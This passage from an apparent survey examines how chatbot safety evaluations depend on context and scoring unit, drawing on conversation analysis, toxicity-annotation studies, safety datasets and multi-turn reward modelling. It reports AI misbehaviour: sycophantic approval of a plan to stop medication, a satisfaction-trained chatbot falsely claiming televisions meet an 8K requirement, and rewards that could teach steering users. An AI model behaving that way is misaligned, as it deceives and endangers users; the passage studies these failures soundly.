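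The mother corrected her son in the turn after his misunderstanding. Schegloff's *Repair After Next Turn* (1992) describes repair in this position as the last chance that the structure of conversation regularly provides to restore mutual understanding. People can still clear up a misunderstanding later, but they have to go back to it. In the medicine conversation, that chance is the chatbot's seventh reply, so a test that ends with the sixth can't show whether the chatbot would have noticed the misunderstanding. This adds to Ball's case for letting a judge read the messages that follow a reply.

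John Heritage made a more general point in the 1980s, that people understand each turn in light of the earlier talk, and the turn then becomes part of the context for the next one. Weilnhammer and colleagues' experiment fits this, since replacing one concerning reply with a safer one made the later replies less concerning too. A score for one reply doesn't include its effect on the replies that follow.

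### Whether conversation has rules

John Searle, who developed Austin's theory of speech acts, denied that conversation has the kind of structure that speech acts have. He thought that speech acts have *constitutive* rules, which make an act what it is, as the rules of chess make a certain position checkmate. For example, an utterance is a promise partly because it counts as taking on an obligation. Searle (2002), in *Conversation*, says that conversations have no such rules. He first presented the argument in 1981, and Parret and Verschueren later published it with responses in *(On) Searle on Conversation*.

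One of Searle's reasons concerns purpose. A promise has a built-in point, but people hold conversations to buy tickets, console friends or pass the time, and what is relevant depends on what they are trying to do. He also argued that the turn-taking rules are not really rules. In his view, people follow a rule only if it helps to cause their behaviour, as when a driver in England keeps left because the rule requires it. He thought nobody followed the turn-taking rules in this sense. When a question obliges someone to speak, he thought the rules for asking questions were enough to explain the obligation.

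In *To Searle on Conversation*, Schegloff replied that Searle had wrongly taken the place where speakers change to be a pause. Speakers change where a unit of talk *could* be complete, and the next speaker often starts there without any pause. In one recording, an old man is talking about how a funfair changed a park, and another man tries to come in. He starts when the old man's sentence could be over and stops when it continues. He does the same at the next possible ending and finally gets his turn at the one after that. He must be following something to time his attempts this way, even if he couldn't say what it was.

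Schegloff also argued that the rules for questions can't replace turn-taking rules. Someone who says "Any a' you guys read that story about Walter Mitty?" asks a question without choosing who should answer. A speaker can also choose someone by looking at them. Since people can ask questions, make offers and complain with or without choosing the next speaker, one account of how speakers choose is simpler than a separate one for each speech act.

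Schegloff seems to have the stronger argument about turn-taking, though part of the dispute was about the word "rule", which he was willing to replace with "practice". But he responded only to what Searle's essay said about turn-taking, and not to its point about purpose, which matters more for safety evaluation. If conversations have no purpose in common, a judge needs some outside standard to decide that one went badly, such as what a crisis line or a tutor is supposed to achieve. Pairs of turns provide a little more of a standard, because a question helps to determine what counts as an answer, as Searle accepted. Even so, a good answer can be a safety failure, as when someone asks for help with a burglary and gets clear instructions.

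It is also somewhat unclear where a chatbot conversation ends. In *Opening Up Closings*, Schegloff and Sacks (1973) treat a single conversation as a real unit, partly because people work together to end it. A chatbot user can stop typing and return to the same window the next day, or continue the discussion in a new window, so the "conversation" in an evaluation may just be whatever the software stored under one heading.

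### The medicine conversation as a sequence

Analysing the invented conversation this way requires more detail. Suppose that in the first two exchanges the user describes waking at four in the morning and feeling sharper, and the chatbot says it is glad. In the third, the user asks how to use the extra hours and gets some tips. In the fourth, the user complains that the medicine makes them slow, and the chatbot sympathises. In the fifth, the user asks whether people ever come off it, and the chatbot says that some do. In the sixth, the user writes, "So I'm going to stop this week. Makes sense, right?", and the chatbot replies, "Yes, that makes sense."

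Since the user ends by asking for confirmation, the "yes" confirms that the plan is sensible. If the message had ended after "this week", it would have been an announcement, and the same reply would have been more ambiguous.

The fifth exchange prepares for the sixth. People often check whether something is acceptable before they say they plan to do it, and the chatbot's reply, "some do", encouraged the user to go ahead. The two exchanges form one sequence, in which the chatbot had two chances to ask what the user's doctor thought. Scoring the replies separately gives them a 4 and an 8, so only the sixth fails. Scoring the sequence would attribute the failure to both.

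The first three exchanges belong to other sequences, which were already complete. But they contain the reports of little sleep and high energy that make the plan particularly dangerous, so the judge needs to read them. Here it would probably be best to score the fifth and sixth exchanges together and give the judge the whole conversation as context. Doing this at scale would require a reliable way to tell where sequences begin and end, which is harder than counting messages. Two analysts might disagree, for example, about whether this sequence starts with the complaint in the fourth exchange.

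### Where a failure could have happened

Conversation analysts count things, but cautiously. In an interview, *On conversation analysis*, Schegloff says that his first study in the field used about 500 cases and a later project on repair more than 1,300, and that each case needed its own careful analysis. The first study, published in 1968, was about how telephone calls begin. In all but one of the calls, the person who answered spoke first. In the exception, nobody spoke after the phone was picked up, so the caller said hello. Schegloff found an explanation that covered this call as well as the others, rather than dismissing it as an error rate of 0.2%. He concluded that the ring of the phone is a summons, which calls for an answer, and that a caller who gets no answer repeats the summons. A safety team that finds one strange failure in 500 conversations may similarly learn more from explaining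 it than from reporting the percentage.

Schegloff (1993), in *Reflections on quantification in the study of conversation*, examines the denominator, the numerator and the domain from which the data come. On the denominator, he argues that a count has little meaning unless the analyst knows where the thing counted could relevantly have occurred. Laughs per minute would be a poor measure of how sociable people are if nobody had said anything funny. Schegloff used silence as another example in his reply to Searle. A listener's silence may be a failure to speak if it follows a question, but not if it comes in the middle of someone else's sentence.

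Safety evaluations usually divide failures by the total number of replies, including many where the chatbot had little opportunity to fail. Suppose a test has 100 conversations of ten replies each. In 80 of the 1,000 replies, the chatbot is responding to something risky, such as a plan to stop a medicine, and 12 of those 80 replies are bad. The failure rate is 1.2% across all replies, but 15% across the replies to something risky. If the tester adds ten replies of harmless small talk to each conversation, the first rate falls to 0.6% and the second stays at 15%.

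A rate per opportunity is also easier to apply outside the test. Testers design conversations to contain far more risky moments than ordinary use does, so the rate per reply in a test is a poor guide to the rate per reply in the product. A developer who knew how often risky moments arise in the product could multiply that frequency by the rate per opportunity to estimate the product's rate per reply, as long as the moments in the test and the product were similarly difficult.

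However, a chatbot's behavior affects how many opportunities to fail it gets. For example, one chatbot might steer users away from a dangerous subject, get 60 opportunities and fail at nine, or 15%. Another might keep offering more help, get 180 and fail at 18. Its rate would be only 10%, but it would have failed twice as often over the same number of conversations. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of opportunities as well as the rate. They should also count unprompted failures separately, since a chatbot can recommend something dangerous in answer to a harmless question.

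The numerator also depends on how failures are counted. If the chatbot approves the plan to stop the medicine and then gives two more replies about how to do it, an evaluator could count three failing replies or one bad decision with two consequences. Either count could be reasonable, but they give different failure rates.

### People talking with machines

The conversation analysis study *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) compares museum visitors talking to Pepper, a robot with scripted dialogue, in 2022 with people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home in 2025 while playing cards or reading the newspaper. Pepper relied on silence to detect when a user had finished speaking. ChatGPT's voice mode apparently did too, though the researchers had to infer this partly from OpenAI's developer documentation. Any speech either system picked up could therefore trigger a reply, even an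 "uh huh" or a remark to somebody else in the room. In both settings, people adjusted how they talked to manage this risk.

Rudaz and colleagues review earlier studies that found similar adjustments. Pelikan and Broth described people learning to speak only in the short periods when a NAO robot could hear them. Oloff found that older adults did much the same with voice assistants. Addlesee and Eshghi, who worked on adapting voice assistants for people with dementia, reported that a short pause in the middle of a sentence often made the assistant start talking.

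These studies make next-turn evidence harder to interpret, though they were not safety evaluations. When two people talk, a listener who raises no objection has usually found nothing to object to, but someone using a voice assistant may be keeping quiet to avoid triggering it again. The number of exchanges can also be misleading. If a user says "I've been thinking of stopping my tablets", pauses, and adds "but my doctor says I shouldn't", the system may reply during the pause. The transcript then contains two exchanges where the user meant to take one turn, and the first reply seems to respond to a complete statement. A judge would need the timing or the audio to see what had happened. People who speak slowly because of illness or distress are probably the most likely to have their turns split like this.

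Some voice systems predict the end of a turn from its wording and intonation instead of waiting for silence. Rudaz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost no commercial voice products used such systems. Typed chat doesn't need to detect the end of a turn, because the user marks it by pressing send.

### What the participants don't show

Schegloff's *In Another Context* (1992) argues that analysts can't treat a factor such as class or gender as relevant just because social theorists consider it important. They have to show that the participants are organising their behaviour around it. A judge who applied this rule strictly to the medicine conversation could not call the reply dangerous, because the user is pleased, the chatbot is agreeable, and neither treats the lack of sleep as a symptom. The danger is apparent only to someone with clinical knowledge. A safety evaluator can use conversation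 analysis to work out what a reply did, but needs another source for the standard of harm.

People in trouble may also avoid showing it. In one of the suicide hotline calls that Sacks studied, the counsellor gave his name, which would normally lead the caller to do the same. The caller said he couldn't hear. The counsellor repeated his name, but the caller never gave his own or refused to give it. Sacks noticed the omission because he knew when a caller would normally give a name. Similarly, if a chatbot asks about self-harm and the user replies by asking about the weather, a judge who sees only the exchange that begins with the user's reply can't tell that the user avoided a question.

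Schegloff's *On Complainability* (2005) examines how people's conduct can show that they regard something as open to complaint even when they don't complain. But a user who takes bad advice, types "ok" and leaves has shown only acceptance. Conversation analysis also has no scale of harm. An analyst can establish that the chatbot confirmed the user's plan, but a clinician would have to decide whether that deserves a 4 or an 8.

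## Annotation studies: the same text labelled with and without context

If earlier exchanges change what a reply conveys, people who have read them should sometimes label the reply differently from people who haven't. Researchers can test this by showing some raters a text with the conversation around it and others the same text alone, then counting the labels that differ. They first did this with comments people post online, because moderators needed to know whether they could judge a comment by itself. More recent studies apply the idea to AI systems.

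### Toxic comments, 2020 and 2021

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) used 250 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of crowdworkers saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged every comment, and nobody belonged to both groups. The previous comment can greatly change how a reply reads. "Great argument!" sounds friendly, but in one thread it answers someone who has just called another editor "inherently stupid".

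The group without context called 11 comments toxic (4.4%), and the group with context called 16 toxic (6.4%). The groups disagreed on 13 comments, although their totals differed by only five, because nine comments were called toxic only with context and four only without it. Only seven comments were called toxic by both groups, so more than half of those called toxic with context were not called toxic without it. If nine labels had changed in each direction, the two percentages would have been identical and would have hidden the effect of context.

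Some of these 13 changes are probably chance, since two groups of three people would disagree about a few comments even if they saw the same thing. If each change were equally likely to go either way, there would be about a 13% chance of at least nine going towards "toxic". Pavlopoulos and colleagues used a different test and report a statistically significant rise. In a larger sample, raters also chose "toxic" more often with context, labelling 1.5% of 10,000 comments toxic, compared with 0.6% of 10,000 other comments without it. But because the two sets of comments were different, we can't tell how many labels context changed.

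*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) reported the opposite result for 8,018 tweets. Crowdworkers labelled each tweet after reading the earlier tweets in its thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the same tweets without the thread. Workers called 18% of the tweets abusive without the thread and 10% with it. The thread often showed that friends were swearing at each other for fun, or that a cruel remark about crime victims was sarcasm aimed at someone who had been cruel about them. The correlation between a tweet containing a swear word and workers calling it abusive was 0.77 without the thread and 0.39 with it. Workers who saw only the tweet seem to have reacted largely to its vocabulary.

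Menini and colleagues also report that the longer the context, the fewer tweets raters called abusive. Their counts support this only in part:

| Tweets before the labelled one | Abusive when judged alone | Abusive with context | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 12% | 42% |
| Two to five | 18% | 10% | 47% |
| Six or more | 14% | 6% | 56% |

Tweets from long threads were milder to begin with, so the drop from 12% to 6% down the third column overstates the effect of reading more context. The relative fall still grows with the length of the thread.

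In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues used 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, a public collection. Each post's score was the share of raters who found it toxic. When raters could read the previous post, the score fell for 24.3% of posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest.

Some of that imbalance comes from the number of raters. Each post had ten original raters, who saw no context, and five new raters, who did. If one of the original ten objected to a post, it scored 10%, which five raters can't reproduce, and usually none of the five would object. Suppose every rater had a 1% chance of objecting to any post, with or without context. The score would then fall for about 9% of posts and rise for about 5%, even though context had no effect. The observed imbalance is larger, about five falls for every two rises,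 so context probably did lower perceived toxicity somewhat, although the two sets of raters were also different people working at different times.

When Xenos and colleagues reduced the scores to toxic or not toxic, 94.7% of posts kept the same label. The other 5.3% changed, which is close to the 5.2% (13 of 250 comments) that Pavlopoulos and colleagues found. Xenos and colleagues say the earlier study found a change in the same direction as theirs, but the earlier study's figures rose with context.

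### Why the directions differ

Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025), in *Graphically Speaking*, present the Wikipedia and Twitter results as contrasting findings. They are more alike than the percentages suggest. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, counted 1,070 changed labels in Menini and colleagues' data. Since the number of abusive tweets fell by 672, about 871 labels must have changed to "not abusive" and 199 to "abusive". This allows a comparison of what happened to each kind of comment:

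| | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic or abusive when judged alone | 11 of 250 (4.4%) | 1,472 of 8,018 (18%) |
| Of these, cleared by raters with context | 4 of 11 (36%) | 871 of 1,472 (59%) |
| Of the others, newly condemned by raters with context | 9 of 239 (3.8%) | 199 of 6,546 (3.0%) |

In both studies, a large share of the comments that looked bad without context were labelled fine with it, and a small share of those that looked fine were labelled bad. The Wikipedia sample had so few bad-looking comments that the second group was larger, and the total labelled bad rose. If the tweet rates applied to a sample in which only 4.4% of comments looked toxic without context, adding context would remove the toxic label from 2.6% of all comments and add it to 2.9%, a slight rise overall. A different starting rate alone is therefore enough to turn a decrease into an increase,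 though a percentage based on 11 comments is very uncertain.

A safety tester who fills a dataset with alarming replies should expect context to lower the failure rate, while one who samples ordinary replies may see it rise. This can happen even if context affects each kind of reply the same way in both datasets.

The material probably contributed too. Friends on Twitter swear at each other affectionately, which is presumably less common among editors arguing about an article. Menini and colleagues' sample may also have had more harmless swearing than Twitter as a whole, because users and Twitter may have removed the worst tweets before the team collected the threads in 2019. By then, fewer than 40% of the tweets originally labelled hateful or abusive were still online, compared with 55% of the others.

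The amount of context seems less important. Among tweets with only one earlier tweet, the share labelled abusive still fell from 20% to 12% when raters saw the context. The Wikipedia raters had about the same amount. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had tried showing more of the discussion, but raters tended to ignore it. They settled on one previous comment and asked raters whether it was more or less toxic than the one they were labelling. That question made raters read the context, but it may also have made them look harder for hostility.

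### When missing context causes disagreement

A changed label doesn't prove that the rater needed the context. A member of Anuchitanukul's team read all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed to find out why. Raters had needed the context for 55% of them. In another 31%, one set of raters had made a mistake, more often the set without context. The remaining 14% were unclear even with context, often because they referred to events outside the conversation, so the choice of label was arbitrary. By this count, about 7% of all the tweets depended on context, compared with the 13% whose label changed.

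That figure rests on one person's judgement, and some cases are debatable. In a thread about sexual assault, one user called a politician "a disgusting excuse for a human". Raters who saw the thread did not flag the tweet, and Anuchitanukul and colleagues counted this as a mistake. Another reader might think the thread justified the remark.

Nouri and colleagues use a set of about 25,000 Reddit comments whose annotators read the full preceding thread and recorded whether they had needed it. The annotators said the thread was critical for a third of the abusive comments, such as a reply that said only "No u" in a chain that began with a homophobic insult. The comments came from forums known for abuse, and the annotators reported their own impressions. Nobody tested whether they would have chosen a different label without the thread.

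Raters without context can agree with each other about as much as raters who have it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and got 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. People who lack the same information often make the same guess. The disagreement caused by missing context appears between a group that has it and a group that doesn't. A tester who runs only one group won't see that disagreement, and can't treat high agreement among the raters as evidence that they had read enough.

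Giving every rater context for every item is expensive, and it changes only about one label in twenty. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which posts were sensitive to context. They used it to pick 250 posts from two million, and clearly more of these were sensitive to context than in a random sample of 250. A similar model might help safety teams decide which replies need a judge who has read the whole conversation.

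### What raters of AI systems label

Chatbot datasets differ in how much raters read and what they score. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains about 334,000 safety labels for roughly 100,000 question-answer pairs. Raters labelled each pair as a whole, and it counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or self-harm. A pair with a dangerous question could therefore be labelled safe if the answer steered the user away from harm, even though a filter that scored each message separately would flag the question.

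Under this scheme, raters would see "Yes, that makes sense" together with the user's plan to stop a medicine, which is much better than seeing the reply alone. But they would not know about the sleepless nights. Ji and colleagues took most of their questions from longer conversations and kept only the first question of each, so no pair includes any earlier conversation. They had to add information to some questions that were too short or incomplete to use.

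A single label for a prompt and its reply also makes it hard to tell how much of the risk came from the model. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, collected one reply to each from GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, and rated prompt and reply independently on a scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity). The reply was less severe than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. About four-fifths of the equally severe pairs were harmless prompts with harmless replies.

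The 3% amounts to 40 pairs, and 32 of them began with a safe prompt. In such cases the model typically added harmful detail that nobody had asked for. These replies were mostly mild, with 29 at the lowest harmful level and none at the highest. But a filter that checked replies only after risky prompts would have missed all 32, which is 23% of the harmful replies in the sample. The prompts were written to cover every level of severity, so none of these rates describes ordinary use.

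If raters are told to score the two sides of an exchange independently and take the instruction literally, they will give "Yes, that makes sense" a severity of 0 whatever came before it. When the reply follows a harmful message, the exchange then looks as if the model reduced the risk. Pairing severity scores therefore works better for replies that contain harmful material than for replies that approve of it.

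Hu and colleagues also found that LLM judges had more trouble with replies than with prompts. GPT-5 caught 92% of the harmful labels in prompts but 48% of those in replies, and most of its warnings about replies were false alarms. Nearly half of its errors on replies involved educational or explanatory text that discussed a harmful subject without being harmful.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. A large and varied group of raters saw each conversation with the chatbot's last turn highlighted, and assessed that turn. Only the first question, about whether the text was in English and understandable, concerned the whole conversation. The paper still often refers to safe and unsafe conversations, even though the safety ratings were of the last turn. *SimBench* (2025),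 which uses the same data to test whether models can predict people's answers, also asks about the "last chatbot response".

So if the chatbot's second reply was dangerous and its last was harmless, the correct DICES label is "safe". Anyone who uses these labels to estimate how many conversations contain a failure will probably underestimate the number.

Raters in DICES saw the conversation and still disagreed. In the part of the dataset that experts also labelled, the experts disagreed with the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations, and in most of these they labelled as unsafe a conversation the crowd had labelled safe. The experts were Google staff who write the guidelines for raters, so the two groups were probably applying different standards, and more context can't resolve that kind of disagreement.

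Recent datasets vary just as much in what they label. *CAREBench* (2026) showed parents a prompt and a reply but told them to judge only the reply. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) labels each reply in relation to the message before it, on the ground that the same supportive wording can help someone with a small worry and harm someone in acute danger. *AICompanionBench* (2026) asks for one verdict on a whole stretch of conversation.

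| Dataset | The judge reads | The judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | One question and its answer | The pair |
| Hu and colleagues | One prompt and its reply | Each separately |
| Aroyo and colleagues | Up to five turns | The last reply |
| *CAREBench* | One prompt and its reply | The reply |
| *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* | The scenario, the user's message and the reply | The reply |
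| *AICompanionBench* | A segment of conversation | The whole segment |

"Unsafe" means something different in each row, so the failure rates aren't comparable.

### Adding a described situation

Context can also be a description of who is asking and why. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) attaches such descriptions to requests that look harmful. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's summary, the test has 450 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe situation, and about 21 people judged each combination. The situation significantly affected their judgements (p < 0.0001). With so many ratings, a p-value that small shows that the effect is real but gives little indication of its size. The situations were also written to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe, so the results don't show how often context matters in ordinary use.

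Seven models judged the same combinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, matching the human majority 89% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues found that commercial models in particular disagreed with people when the situation was safe. These models date from 2024.

CASE-Bench raters can take the description as true, but in a real chat the chatbot often has only the user's word that they are a nurse or a locksmith. A judge who is given the description as fact may excuse a reply that was reckless given what the chatbot could know.

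### What raters write when they have space

Most of these datasets offer raters a fixed list of harms. *Just a Strange Pic*, a 2025 conference paper by Wang, Díaz and colleagues, studied 5,372 free comments from people rating AI-generated images. The 637 raters could mark an image as biased, sexually explicit or violent, but in their comments they also wrote about fear, confusion and distorted faces. They mentioned fear more than any other emotion, often about images they had not labelled harmful. Some raters saw a distorted face as a technical fault, while one took it as a sign of pain.

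The comments also show that many raters judged the prompt as well as the image, although the instructions asked them to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others apparently counted a mismatch between the image and the prompt as harmful. The parents in *CAREBench* were similarly told to ignore one half of what they read, and some may have found it just as hard. A dataset's stated unit is therefore what raters were told to score, and their actual judgements may cover more.

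Images differ from chat, and a minority of raters wrote a disproportionate share of the comments. A third of the raters wrote none, and 90 wrote more than 20 each. But every rater gave harm ratings, and on average they rated images as more harmful to other people than to themselves. The gap was 0.34 points on a five-point scale among White raters and 0.14 among Black raters. When raters are asked whether something is "harmful", each has to imagine who might be harmed.

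### Judges who know the user

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, specify that person. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that resembled ones people ask on Reddit and contained no personal details. An LLM judge (OpenAI's o3) scored each answer twice on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once with a profile of a particular user. People with professional experience in health care or finance wrote the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability.

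When the judge had the user's profile, the score for the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For users of medium vulnerability, the score fell from 5 to 4 on health answers and hardly changed on financial ones. For the least vulnerable users, it stayed at 5 or rose slightly. An average over all users would hide much of this variation, just as the net change in toxic comments hid changes in both directions.

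The chatbots in this comparison knew nothing about the user, so the lower score reflects the user's situation more than the quality of the answer. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. The chatbots could then adapt their answers, and the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4. The judge with the full profile and the judge without it still differed by about one point. Using the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those that users said they would mention, made no significant difference, probably because the two lists were nearly the same. For health questions, they shared 4.5 of the top five facts on average.

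The main weakness is the judge, whose scores Kempermann and colleagues didn't check against experts. Weilnhammer and colleagues did make this check for their own framework, with clinicians. A judge asked to consider a user with debt, isolation and chronic illness may lower the score without identifying anything in the answer that would hurt that user. Rescoring the answers with profiles that are equally bleak but irrelevant to the question would help rule this out. Other work already uses the version of the scale without a profile. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), for example, the judge reads the last five turns and scores the final reply.

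Alloula and colleagues did test irrelevant context, though their context was a short explanation of an unfamiliar term in a user's request. On 194 English requests containing recent slang or events, the right explanation raised their LLM judges' average F1 (an accuracy score from 0 to 1) by 0.06. Explanations taken from other requests made no notable difference. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the right explanations gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges could already interpret the terms. Context seems to help an LLM judge most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as the reports of little sleep would in the medicine conversation.

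### Context and scored unit

In these experiments, raters score the same unit, such as a comment, tweet or answer, with and without its context. The results are therefore evidence about how context affects judgments, but they don't show whether a single verdict on a whole conversation would be more accurate than a verdict on each reply.

The difference matters when harm builds up gradually, as in the medicine conversation. Even a judge with the full history might reasonably pass each of the first five replies if nobody asks whether the conversation as a whole was leading somewhere dangerous. To test whether that question changes the verdict, researchers would have to give judges the same complete transcript and ask some to score each reply and others to score the conversation.

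They would also need to measure how often verdicts differ by chance. Two groups that score the same transcript in the same way will still disagree on some verdicts, and Anuchitanukul and colleagues attributed 45% of the changed tweet labels to causes other than a need for context. A third group that repeats one of the two conditions would show how many verdicts change when the context and unit stay the same.

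## Training signals: what reward models and safety classifiers judge

Developers also use judgements of replies to train chatbots, so which unit is judged can change how a chatbot behaves as well as how safe it looks. A *reward model* learns from people's preferences and scores replies during training, so the chatbot learns to write replies that score well. A *safety classifier* labels messages or conversations as safe or unsafe, often while the product is running, and the developer can block whatever it flags.

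### Learning from pairs of replies

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters read a conversation so far, *x*, and choose the better of two possible next replies, *y*₁ and *y*₂. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and developers adjust the model until its scores predict the raters' choices through this formula:

P(*y*₁ preferred) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

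Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the rater's choice. A reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

Because the history *x* is part of the formula, the reward model can learn that "Yes, that makes sense" is a bad answer to a plan to stop taking a medicine. But both replies follow the same history, so anything the score adds for the history alone cancels out in the subtraction, and the model can't learn from the comparison whether the conversation had gone well up to that point. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets consist mainly of such comparisons, either in single exchanges or in longer conversations that differ only in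 the last reply.

Suppose a user asks whether to stop a medicine. Reply A is a confident general answer that scores 0.8, but it takes the conversation in the wrong direction, so the chatbot's next reply scores only 0.2. Reply B asks which medicine the user takes. It scores 0.6, but the user's answer helps the chatbot give a next reply that scores 0.7. Training that rewards only the immediate reply favours A, even though B has the higher total (1.3 versus 1.0).

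In this example, adding up the reply scores would make B win without anyone judging a whole conversation, as long as the later reply counts for more than 40% as much as the first. But a conversation can still be bad when each reply scores well. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that drafts an article's introduction and conclusion, each helpful by itself, without considering how they fit together.

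Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that it is very hard for raters comparing A with B to predict how the conversation will continue, because the value of a clarifying question depends on how the user reacts and what the chatbot then does with the answer.

### Comparing whole conversations

Shani and colleagues collected preferences between complete conversations. They trained a language model to teach a topic to a simulated student, but didn't tell the model how the student liked to learn. One version learned from comparisons of two whole lessons, and another from comparisons of two replies at the same point in a lesson. For the reply comparisons, they told the judge to consider how each reply would affect the rest of the lesson.

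Google's Gemini Ultra judged the lessons and preferred those from the conversation-trained version 82% of the time for the larger of two models and 55% of the time for the smaller. Gemini Ultra had also supplied the preferences used in training, and no people took part. The experiment is good evidence that training on whole conversations produces lessons that a judge of whole conversations prefers, but not that real students would learn more from them.

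In another test, the model played a car dealer whose reward was the sale price. Shani and colleagues note that asking too high a price may look bad at first but turn out to be good strategy. Models can learn this kind of planning from a conversation-level reward. It is useful in a tutor but worrying in a salesman, because a chatbot trained this way could learn to steer a user over many replies towards whatever the reward measures.

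Comparing two long conversations takes people much more time than comparing two replies, so Li and colleagues generated the comparisons automatically. Language models playing the user and the assistant continued each conversation in two versions, one of which used a hidden instruction to make the assistant's reply worse at every turn. The researchers added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it to pick the best of several candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the resulting conversations higher than those produced with an ordinary reward model. Gemini 1.5 Pro had also written the extra pairs, so this result may partly reflect its biases. Still, the reward model chose one reply at a time, so data about whole conversations may improve decisions about single replies too.

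### Rewarding a reply for what follows it

Wu and colleagues give the reward to a single reply but calculate it from later turns. A language model playing the user continues the conversation after each candidate reply *m*, and the reward is the expected score of the conversations that result:

reward(*m*) = E[*R*(history + *m* + simulated continuation)]

The conversation score *R* combines success at the user's task, an LLM judge's rating of how interactive the chatbot was, and a penalty for length. In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately but makes several wrong guesses about what the user needs, while another asks questions first. A judge that rated each reply on its own for helpfulness preferred the code, but the reward from simulated continuations was clearly higher for the questions. Simulating two exchanges ahead gave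 a reasonable balance between better results and the amount of simulation required.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with a chatbot. Training raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4%. One user of the untrained model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But the trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but directly answered only 72% of clear ones, down from 90%.

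The method depends on how well a language model imitates users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, while the same judges scored every conversation as a whole. They asked 283 people to compare the results. Training with a model told to role-play a user raised the assistant's reward, but people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51% of the time, about what chance would give. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

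Even a rating of the complete conversation can come too early. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. When the shoppers rated the service at the end of the conversation, training raised their satisfaction but lowered the value of their purchases, until on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot claimed that two televisions met a shopper's requirement for 8K resolution when neither did. When the shoppers learned a simulated outcome before rating the service, both satisfaction and value rose. The second method also did better in a study with real participants. In the medicine conversation, the user would probably rate both the sixth reply and the whole conversation highly, and change their mind only after a relapse.

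*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) proposes a reward based on the shape of the interaction. The researchers convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far the conversation drifts from the user's goal, how much the chatbot repeats itself, and how long each side takes. They had about 2,100 conversations with users' satisfaction ratings. A model using only these measurements identified the better-rated of two conversations 68% of the time. A language model reading the transcripts did so 70% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 80%. They tested only prediction and didn't train a chatbot on the signal. The target was again satisfaction, so a smooth, friendly conversation that ends with approval of a dangerous plan might score very well.

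### Which reply earned the credit

A single score for a conversation doesn't show which replies made it good or bad. If the medicine conversation gets a bad score and training applies that score equally to all six replies, it discourages the harmless early ones along with the approval of the plan. Harmless replies also appear in conversations with good scores, so these errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset. Longer conversations need more data for this to happen.

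The 2024 paper *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* divides a conversation's overall rating among its replies, using cues to how listeners reacted. Training Llama 2 on only the overall rating or only the reactions often made it worse, while training on both improved it on six of eight measures.

Newer methods take the reactions from a simulated user. *MIMESIS* (2026) rewards conversations that went better than others about the same task, and turns the simulated user's thoughts about each reply into coaching notes for the chatbot. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user scores every reply. A small assistant trained on these scores met more checklist requirements than one trained on a separate judge's scores, and the training needed much less computing power. For safety, though, the separate judge has an advantage,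 because a realistic simulation of the user in the medicine conversation would reward "Yes, that makes sense".

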